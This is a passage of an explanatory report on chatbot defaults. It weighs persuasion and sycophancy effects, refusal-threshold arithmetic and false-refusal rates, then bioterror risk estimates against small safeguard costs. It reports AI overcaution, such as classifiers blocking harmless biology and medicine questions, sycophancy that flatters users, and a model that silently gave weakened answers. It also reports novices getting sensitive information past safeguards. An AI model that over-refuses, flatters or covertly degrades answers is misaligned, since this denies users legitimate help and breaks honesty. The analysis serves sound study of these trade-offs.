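A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers believe the two were the same size and differed only in the later stages of training, when companies also shape a chatbot's tone and habits. They estimate that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add only about 3.2 points. A routine update can therefore greatly change how persuasive a chatbot is, although both versions were following instructions to persuade.

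In elections, the effects were smaller. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a leading candidate in the United States, Canada or Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. People who had favored the other candidate moved roughly 2 to 4 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's candidate, while the chatbot had little effect on people who already agreed with it, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure, the shift was more than 10 points, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

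These chatbots were told to take a side, which chatbots don't normally do. A slight slant in an answer about taxes would presumably change opinions much less. But people may be less guarded when they ask an ordinary question. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). The researchers also measured opinions rather than votes.

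Nearly all the experiments on persuasion, advice and well-being described here used models from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may have different effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than people who are experts at persuasion.

### What happens with repeated use

The earlier illustration of 120,000 lasting rifts a year assumed that twelve conversations do twelve times as much harm as one. That may be wrong, because in persuasion experiments most of a conversation's effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained a month after participants talked to GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained.

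Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each pushes their opinion equally far in the same direction, and 60 percent of the effect fades within a month. The total then depends on what happens to the other 40 percent:

| What happens to the effect | Total right after the twelfth conversation |
|---|---|
| None of it fades | 12 times the effect of one |
| 60% fades in the first month, and the rest stays | 5.4 times |
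| 60% of what is left fades every month | 1.7 times |

The experiments can't distinguish the last two possibilities because they measured opinions only once after the conversation. Multiplying by twelve probably overstates the effect in both cases, and by even more if the same arguments became less persuasive each time.

The effects of repeated sycophancy don't seem to follow one pattern over time either. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks. Compared with users of the neutral AI, users of the sycophantic one became 0.37 points more inclined, on a seven-point scale, to seek advice from it rather than from friends and family. This difference appeared early and lasted for the three weeks, but their sense that the AI understood them kept growing,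 and faster than it did among users of the neutral AI.

Users of the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. But they spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did, felt about as well understood by them, and were no less willing to consider that they might be wrong. The researchers had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs confirmation. They had also chosen topics on which flattery could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so everyday use would probably have a smaller effect.

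The difference in satisfaction was 0.2 standard deviations. If one person were chosen at random from each group, the user of the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. Rose's reasoning suggests that a shift that hardly matters to the typical user may still be important. If satisfaction follows a bell curve and everyone's score falls by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of very dissatisfied people, those more than two standard deviations below the original average, rises by more than half, from 2.3 to 3.6 percent.

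The experiment gives some evidence that the shift is widespread. The main effects were no larger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues also found that people's traits made little difference to how sycophancy affected their judgment of a quarrel.

In a three-week experiment reported in *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues found that people increasingly brought subjective personal questions to a sycophantic AI. The increase with a balanced AI wasn't statistically significant, but a direct comparison found no difference between the two trends. The experiment therefore doesn't show that sycophancy makes people more reliant on AI over time.

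Repeated conversations can have a lasting effect that an estimate based on a single conversation might miss. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, people who had one conversation with a warm model were no more interested in AI companionship a month later than people who had one with a cold model. Among people who talked to a model every weekday for four weeks, the warm versions raised interest by about 6 points out of 100 compared with the cold ones.

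Participants also grew more attached to the AI while enjoying the conversations less. Their sadness about the conversations ending rose by about 2 points a week, and it rose faster with warmer models. When the experiment ended, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. People who had talked to it daily were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it once, although the researchers hadn't assigned people randomly to those groups.

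Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Among 100 million people, that would be more than 4 million people. The evidence for this estimate is fairly weak, though, and the gap between the warm and cold versions was wider than most updates would create.

A chatbot could also push people's political views further apart without changing the average opinion in a country. A sycophantic chatbot could do this by telling supporters of each candidate that they were right, whereas one that leaned toward one candidate would push everyone in the same direction. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that even one conversation with a sycophantic AI can make people's political views more extreme.

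## What is gained and lost when a refusal threshold moves?

Moving a chatbot's refusal threshold leaves most conversations unchanged but may deprive the users it does affect of a whole answer, whereas changing how readily the chatbot agrees with people slightly affects a great many conversations. Lowering the threshold makes the chatbot refuse more often, which stops more people who want to do harm but also turns away more people who don't. Companies have published measurements of both errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the trade-off is easier to quantify than it is for most defaults.

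### When a refusal does more good than harm

A model usually can't tell who is asking. Suppose it estimates a probability p that the person behind a request will misuse the answer. If the model answers, the expected harm is p × uplift × harm, and the expected good is (1 − p) × benefit. If it refuses, it causes neither. It should therefore refuse when

p × uplift × harm > (1 − p) × benefit.

| Quantity | Meaning | How well a company can measure it |
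|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the request is an attempt at misuse | Poorly, because people hide bad intentions and the company knows only about the misuse it detects |
| Uplift | Share of the harm that would not have happened without the model's help | Partly, by comparing people who attempt a harmless stand-in task with and without the model |
| Harm | Damage done if the misuse succeeds | Fairly well for common crimes such as fraud, and hardly at all for events that have never happened |
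| Benefit | What a legitimate user gains compared with the next-best source | Possible with experiments, but difficult because the gain varies so much between users |

Solving for p gives the refusal threshold:

threshold = benefit ÷ (benefit + uplift × harm).

If misuse would do ten times as much harm, after allowing for uplift, as a legitimate answer does good, the model should refuse when the probability of misuse is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If misuse would do 10,000 times as much harm, the threshold is about 1 in 10,000, and the model should refuse even a request that is 99.9 percent likely to be legitimate. A threshold that suits questions about picking locks would therefore be far too lax for questions about growing dangerous viruses.

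Both sides of the inequality depend on what people could find elsewhere. Anthropic describes help with causing serious harm as uplift if the person couldn't have received that help from other sources, such as a search engine. If a search engine would give a malicious user the same instructions, the uplift is close to zero. But a legitimate user could find them there too, so a refusal delays that user only a little. A company will set its threshold too high if it counts the full benefit of its answers but only the uplift to malicious users, and too low if it does the reverse.

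### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a week in a sensitive category, and 1 in 100,000 is malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious requests and 99,999,000 legitimate ones. A stricter setting would raise the share of misuse the model catches from 80 to 90 percent, and the share of legitimate requests it refuses from 1 to 2 percent.

The stricter setting stops 100 more malicious requests a week and turns away about one million more legitimate ones. It does more good than harm only if the average malicious request it stops would have done more than about 10,000 times as much harm as the average false refusal.

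If a false refusal wastes five minutes of someone's time, 10,000 of them waste 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Stopping one more malicious request has to be worth that much. Preventing a fraud that wipes out a family's savings might be, but preventing a slightly better-written scam email probably isn't, especially if the scammer would have written a serviceable one anyway. If the chatbot's help makes the difference in only one attempt in ten, the harm has to be 100,000 times as bad as a false refusal. A weapon that could kill thousands of people would easily meet that standard, which is why such harms can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

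The result depends heavily on how common misuse is:

| Share of requests that are malicious | Extra malicious requests stopped | Extra false refusals | False refusals per malicious request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 999,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 999,990 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 999,999 | 100,000 |

If a company's estimate of the base rate is off by a factor of ten, its estimate of the break-even point will be off by the same factor. The base rate is one of the hardest quantities to measure.

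A stricter setting should be judged by what it adds to the original one, because it can do more good than harm overall and still be the worse choice. At the stricter setting, the model refuses about two million legitimate requests a week to stop 900 malicious ones, or about 2,200 for each. If misuse does 5,000 times as much harm as a false refusal, this does more good than harm, but the original setting already stopped 800 malicious requests with half as many false refusals. Counting each false refusal as one unit of harm, the original setting does about 3 million units of net good a week (800 × 5,000 − 1 million), and the stricter one about 2.5 million (900 × 5,000 − 2 million).

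### Measured rates

Companies publish test results for a new model in a report called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 comes close to showing a threshold moving. Anthropic gave several models the same harmful and harmless requests, once with no system prompt and once with the system prompt of its consumer app, claude.ai, which contains safety instructions. The harmless requests were on sensitive subjects, such as drugs or violence. In every model, adding the prompt made the handling of harmful requests safer and false refusals more common:

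| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | False refusals | Extra false refusals per extra harmful request handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% | 7,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% | 17,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% | 22,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% | 38,000 |

The last column, which is not Anthropic's, shows the measured changes applied to traffic in which 1 in 100,000 requests is malicious. The ratios are similar to the 10,000 in the worked example, but they are rough because test requests differ from real ones and Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in its products.

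A company can also reduce both errors at once by making the model better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. With the system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests safely slightly more often than Sonnet 5 did, with less than a quarter as many false refusals. By contrast, Anthropic found that on cybersecurity tasks, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

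Classifiers can add to the refusals a chatbot already makes. When Anthropic tested its first classifiers on users' messages and Claude's replies, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant, but the test couldn't rule out a real increase of that size, which would mean 380,000 more refusals across 100 million conversations.

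The next version did much better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real traffic, or 50,000 in 100 million. Anthropic achieved this partly by checking in two stages. A test of the model's internal activity, which uses very little compute, screens every exchange, and a more powerful classifier examines only those that look suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anyone. For example, if the first stage wrongly flagged 5 percent of legitimate exchanges and the second wrongly confirmed 1 percent of those, the system would refuse only 0.05 percent of legitimate exchanges.

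Rates this low are averages over everything people ask. In some subjects, refusals are much more common and vary widely between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that described similar tasks but involved different proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous germ, and one from a toxin or an even more tightly controlled germ. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent.

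A high refusal rate didn't mean that a model was good at recognizing risk. Weidener and colleagues scored the models with Youden's J, the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refused everything would score zero. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests.

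Youden's J gives equal weight to false refusals and missed risky requests, which would be right only in special cases. If nearly everyone who asks is a legitimate scientist, a model with a slightly lower J but very few false refusals could do more good. The "risky" requests weren't necessarily malicious. One was for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which a scientist might also use to neutralize the toxin.

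A model that refuses more often can reject many more harmless requests without clearly rejecting more harmful ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on biological sequences, some of them from toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to engage with 76 percent of the toxins and 7 percent of the benign sequences, while Claude Sonnet 5 declined 83 percent and 38 percent. The difference on toxins is within the margin of error, but the difference on benign sequences is far outside it. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of either kind.

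### Sending a request to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request, a company can still give the user an answer from another model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions.

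Rerouting changes the rule for refusals. It does more good than harm when

p × uplift avoided × harm > (1 − p) × benefit lost.

Suppose the older model gives legitimate users 90 percent of the benefit and malicious users no uplift. Legitimate users then lose a tenth as much from a false alarm as they would from a refusal, and the break-even point in the worked example falls from 10,000 to 1,000. If the older model gives malicious users half the uplift, the break-even point is 2,000. Either way, the company can justify many more false alarms than it could if each one ended in a refusal.

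Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin," and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to an older model.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test from that month, found that Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions. These included all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. Fable 5 blocked fewer in virology, the more sensitive subject (11 of 15), and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test used Anthropic's coding tool, where a blocked question produced an error message instead of an answer from the older model.

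Anthropic argued that the alternative to such a wide margin was to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months. Compared with a delay, a biology student who got an answer from Opus 4.8 had lost nothing, because that was the best generally available Claude model the week before. The argument weakens over time, because once the model is out, the alternative to a wide margin is a narrower one.

Anthropic has since moved the margin in both directions. On June 30, it announced a stricter cybersecurity classifier that it said would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests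 and professional research with dangerous potential. If it did, most of the improvement came from more accurate classification rather than a looser threshold, but the announcement gives no before-and-after figures for how much misuse the classifier catches.

Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than Opus 5. The newer Fable 5.2 also switches models. Anthropic blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

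Whether the user knows about the switch matters too. At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After an outcry, the company apologized and began sending these requests visibly to Opus 4.8, as the software developer Simon Willison reported. Each hidden false alarm can do more harm than an open refusal, because a user who isn't told may rely on the weakened answer instead of looking for a better one elsewhere.

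### Partial answers

A model can also answer part of a question. OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that replaced this in GPT-5, which is based on the safety of the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model can now give an overview of well-known methods without the details that would help someone steal a car. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to do harm.

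During training, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. With illustrative scores, a dangerous but very helpful reply earns 0 × 1 = 0, a curt refusal earns 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and a safe overview earns 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. A refusal with an explanation and a useful suggestion also counts as helpful, so the model learns to offer more than an apology.

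This replaces one threshold with two. Suppose a partial answer gives a legitimate user 70 percent of the benefit of a full one, and a malicious user only 10 percent of the uplift. If misuse of a full answer would do 10,000 times as much harm as a legitimate answer does good, then

- a full answer is best when p is below about 1 in 30,000,
- a partial answer is best between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 1,400, and
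- a refusal is best above that.

If the model could only answer fully or refuse, it would have to refuse everything above 1 in 10,000. The advantage of partial answers depends on separating the useful part from the dangerous part. If a partial answer kept 70 percent of both the benefit and the uplift, it would never be the best choice.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method. The safe-completion version gave safer replies to ambiguous requests and was about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe replies to harmless or ambiguous requests were also slightly more helpful. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, although the researchers think these extra failures were probably less serious.

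GPT-5 also gave safe replies more often than the older model o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differed in much more than safety training. On questions about biological dangers, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

An AI model did this grading, and part of the gain in helpfulness comes from how the scale works. A bare refusal gets the lowest score, so a model that adds advice to its refusals will look more helpful whether or not anyone wants the advice. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's rules give better evidence. For 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior, they rated 90 percent of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87 percent for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version's reply more helpful 53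 percent of the time, and the other version's more helpful 30 percent of the time. But these reviewers were judging replies to other people's questions, and nobody tracked the users afterward.

Partial answers make false refusals harder to count. Half of the 18 leading models in the protein-design test sometimes hedged but still helped with the riskiest requests, which a simple count of refusals would miss. A later paper, *ALTSTEER* (2026), tries to improve refusals by adding explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses.

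### Health questions

Fable 5's safety margin affected ordinary people who asked about their health. The August update was meant to reduce switches to the weaker model when users wanted help interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms, or when health professionals needed help with clinical tasks. In the June test, Fable 5 blocked 8 of 15 college medicine questions, including one about how muscles recover after intense exercise. With so few questions, the true block rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to more than three-quarters.

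The benefit of a health answer varies widely, though the worked example sets it at five minutes. Many people ask for something they could easily look up. For someone deciding at night whether chest pain can wait until morning, an answer could help a great deal or, if it is bad, be worse than none. The benefit in the rule is therefore an average of large gains, large losses and many answers that change nothing.

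That average is hard to estimate from the available evidence. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting gain in well-being in their experiment, which is a reason not to assume that every health answer has a large benefit, but well-being scores don't measure whether anyone got a diagnosis sooner.

How much is lost when a model refuses also depends on what the person does next, and there is little public evidence about that. Anthropic's figures show how often Fable 5 switched models, and its system cards report how often a model refuses, but neither shows whether the person then tried a search engine, another chatbot or a pharmacist, or gave up.

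Suppose one million people receive a false refusal to a health question, and 900,000 of them find an equally good answer elsewhere in five minutes. Together they lose 75,000 hours. Nearly all the others drop the question and come to no harm, but ten put off treatment for a serious illness. The harm to those ten could easily outweigh all the lost time. But if the refusals also prompted 20 people to see a doctor about a serious illness that the chatbot would have told them to ignore, the refusals might do more good than harm overall. A study that counted only refusals couldn't distinguish these cases.

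The same question can also come from very different people. A parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, a nurse checking a prescription and someone planning to poison a relative might all ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A poisoner could find the answer in a pharmacy leaflet, so the uplift is tiny, while a worried parent may need it within minutes. The rule favors answering, and adding the number of a poison control center. (Someone in danger of suicide might ask too, which makes recognizing distress important here.)

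Questions about illegal drugs are harder. In Anthropic's tests without a system prompt, they accounted for most of the gap in safety between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection but then described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic counted replies like this as failures because they included practical detail, even though many discouraged drug use. It described its grading as deliberately conservative. The same detail might prevent an infection in someone who is going to inject anyway, so a stricter default would improve the model's safety score but might put that person at greater risk.

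### Who gets refused most often

The average rate of false refusals can be low because most people rarely ask about sensitive subjects. If a chatbot wrongly refused 1 percent of sensitive questions, someone who asks one a month would be wrongly refused about once in eight years, while a nurse who asks 20 a shift would be wrongly refused at least once in 18 percent of shifts. At 2 percent, it would happen to the first person about once in four years and to the nurse in 33 percent of shifts.

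That assumes a nurse's questions are no more likely to be flagged than anyone else's, but technical questions often are. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's early classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26 percent in a test written for experts. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were too limited to interpret the chemistry correctly.

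Researchers can also lose more from each refusal now that many have a model run a chain of specialized programs, for instance to design a protein and then check its structure. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. Refusals can interfere with testing too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organizations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8.

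People who work with abusive language face false refusals because the text looks harmful even though their task isn't. *GMP* (2026), a test of content moderation, found that GPT-oss 20B, an open model from OpenAI, failed on more than 90 percent of examples, most often by returning nothing. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. Refusals were most common for a collection of posts that often named ethnic, religious or other groups, reaching 32.5 percent in one model. The models probably treated the group names as a sign of harm. If so, people trying to clean up abuse aimed at their own community would get less help than people dealing with ordinary insults.

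Models can also respond differently depending on who the user is supposed to be. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested prompts that gave a model a social identity to adopt. A mid-sized Google Gemma 2 model wrongly refused 13 percent of these prompts when asked to judge how offensive something was, while Meta's Llama 3 models refused almost none. These are all older models, and the differences between them suggest that developers can reduce unequal treatment.

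A threshold that works well in English may not work in a language with little training text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes an attempt to make models refuse harmful requests in such languages more reliably. The harmful requests that models still answered, and the harmless ones they newly refused, tended to lie close to the line a classifier drew between harmful and harmless, so poor calibration explains part of both errors. Adjusting the threshold would fix most of the remaining missed refusals in Gemma but not in Alibaba's Qwen models, because Qwen often failed to refuse even when the classifier had correctly classified the request as harmful.

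Anthropic's overall false-refusal rates combine seven languages, including English, Hindi and Korean. An average of 0.34 percent could mean a rate of 0.34 percent in each language, or almost zero in six and more than 2 percent in the seventh. The average also doesn't measure false refusals in languages outside the test.

Knowing more about the user can reduce some of these burdens. Evidence that someone is a practicing biologist lowers p, so the model can answer a question from them that it would refuse from a stranger. Anthropic considers "account trust signals" when its classifiers assess requests to its Opus models, and it gives verified life scientists access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. A scientist at a large institute can probably prove who she is easily, but a patient reading about his own rare disease has no professional credential to show, and a student may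 not have one yet.

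## When do rare catastrophes outweigh the sum of small effects?

Some safeguards cost every user a little in order to make a rare disaster less likely. For example, a company might add a check that slightly delays every reply but stops more requests for help with biological weapons. The refusal rule compares harm and benefit for a single request. The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that affects everyone for a year, which does more good than harm when

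fall in the yearly probability of disaster × size of the disaster > people × average yearly cost per person.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose the check costs each of a billion users ten seconds a week. Over a year, each person loses just under nine minutes, and together they lose about 16,500 years. If the average victim of a disaster would have lived another 40 years, that is as much time as 410 deaths take away. For a disaster that would kill one million people, the safeguard breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability by

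410 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 4 in 10,000.

Changing the assumed probability by a factor of ten can reverse the answer:

| Fall in yearly probability | Expected deaths prevented per year | Compared with the 410 lifetimes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 24 times as many |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.4 times as many |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About a quarter as many |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About a fortieth as many |

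Someone who assumes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and someone who assumes 1 in 10,000 will disagree about whether to keep the safeguard, and they would have to wait thousands of years for experience to settle it.

Equating lost time with deaths is contestable. Death ends a person's plans and relationships and leaves other people grieving. Losing nine minutes scattered over a year has none of these effects, and many users would have done little with those ten seconds anyway. Whether small losses can be added up and weighed against deaths at all is a moral question that calculation can't answer.

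Converting both sides to money gives a similar result. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million each. The billion users lose 144 million hours a year, which is equivalent to about 170 deaths if an hour is worth $10 and about 430 if it is worth $25. The choice of method therefore matters much less than the probability of a catastrophe.

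Small effects can also include deaths. If the safeguard sometimes blocked health answers, and one user in ten million died each year as a result, that would add 100 deaths to the harm it causes. Those deaths could be counted directly, without converting seconds into lives.

### Why past averages mislead

Losses are heavy-tailed when the few worst events make up most of the expected total. Imagine a kind of disaster that comes in three sizes:

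| Deaths per event | Yearly probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Certain | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The largest events account for 77 percent of the expected deaths, but there is a 99.5 percent chance that 50 years of records would not include one. A typical 50-year record would include 50 small events and one medium one, for an average of 30 deaths a year, when the true figure is 130. If the largest event then happened in year 51, the average would jump to about 19,600, which is 150 times the true figure.

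Statisticians often describe such losses with a power law, in which the probability of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^(−a). If a is greater than 1, the worst fraction q of events accounts for q^(1 − 1/a) of total losses. When a is 1.2, the worst 1 percent of events cause 46 percent of all losses. By contrast, the tallest 1 percent of adults account for slightly more than 1 percent of all adults' combined height. If a is 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite, and the average of recorded losses keeps climbing as records get longer.

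No single ten-second delay has much effect on the total, so a company can measure delays for a week and predict next year's total quite well. It can't predict epidemics this way. ChatGPT has been available for four years, and even if the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic had been 1 in 10 in each of them, there would have been a 66 percent chance of seeing none.

### Published estimates of the risk

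Because the historical record is little help, researchers break the risk into steps or ask experts to estimate it. Righetti, of the research organization GovAI, did both for attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. His model combines the number of people with the relevant education, the share who could make a virus, the share whom authorities would stop, the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

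He then estimated the effect of AI crossing two thresholds. One is enabling an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. The other is helping to write attack plans that experts would judge satisfactory. He estimated that, without further safeguards, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

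Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* covers a broader risk, any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. The higher figure in the last row is the experts' estimate if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems:

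| Estimate | Baseline yearly probability | With more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% |

If Righetti's central estimates are right, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, and the ten-second safeguard is worthwhile if it prevents at least 3.4 percent of them. With his reviewers' estimates, it would have to prevent about 7 percent. But the ranges are very wide. At the low end of both of Righetti's ranges for deaths, AI adds only about 1,000 a year, and the safeguard would have to prevent 39 percent of them.

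The median of such a wide range can also understate the risk. Righetti's median is 14,000, with a 90 percent range from 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average would be about 60,000, because the few worst possibilities raise it so much. A calculation of expected deaths should use the average, but the average depends mostly on the part of the range researchers know least about.

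Experts can also misjudge how quickly AI will improve. Most of those surveyed expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. The risk may have risen earlier than they expected, or the test may have been a poorer guide to danger than they assumed.

### How much the models help

Experiments can test one step in these estimates, which is how much a model helps a novice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. A random half could use leading AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

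So few people finished that the comparison is weak. Pooling results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made completing the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests don't explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

A rough calculation shows that whether the ten-second safeguard is worthwhile depends on where in that interval the true effect lies. With Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year, the central estimate adds 640 deaths a year, and the safeguard would have to prevent 64 percent of them to break even. The top of the interval adds 2,700, and preventing 15 percent would be enough. At the bottom, AI reduces the risk, so there are no added deaths to prevent. The calculation assumes that AI changes only attackers' success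 in the laboratory, and by the same proportion for every attacker.

The models helped far more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own trial of Claude Opus 4 found a 2.53-fold improvement.

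The results may differ because laboratory work takes manual skill and practice that a chatbot can't easily provide. But all these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, cites evidence that current models can accurately guide someone through producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. The small effect in the laboratory trial therefore offers little reassurance about today's models.

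A single company's safeguard also prevents less harm if attackers can switch to another model. Before releasing its Beam model, the company Reflection therefore tested whether it helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did, which they could already use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the trial was small, its result wasn't statistically significant and it involved no laboratory work. But it was the right comparison for a release decision because it concerned the harm Beam would add.

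The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is more encouraging about industry-wide safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, that estimate fell to 0.4 percent if companies kept the parameters of their most capable models private and protected those models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

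For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the smallest the survey counted, that reduction would prevent 850 expected deaths a year, about twice the loss from the ten-second safeguard. If the DNA screening accounted for more than about half of the reduction, the companies' share would be too small to offset that loss. For an epidemic that kills a million people, a share one-tenth as large would be enough to offset it.

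### The case for putting catastrophes first

When a company withdraws a bad default, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update within days, the harm already done remains but stops growing. An epidemic could keep spreading even after the company changed its chatbot.

A company that is unsure of the risk has a reason to keep a safeguard while it finds out more. Suppose it thinks the ten-second check is equally likely to lower the yearly probability of a million deaths by 1 in 1,000 or by 1 in 100,000, and that a year of research will show which. If it keeps the check and the smaller figure is right, the time users lose that year will be worth 400 more lives than the check was expected to save. If it drops the check and the larger figure is right, the expected loss will be 590 lives more than the time saved is worth. The company can also correct the first mistake at any time by dropping the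 check.

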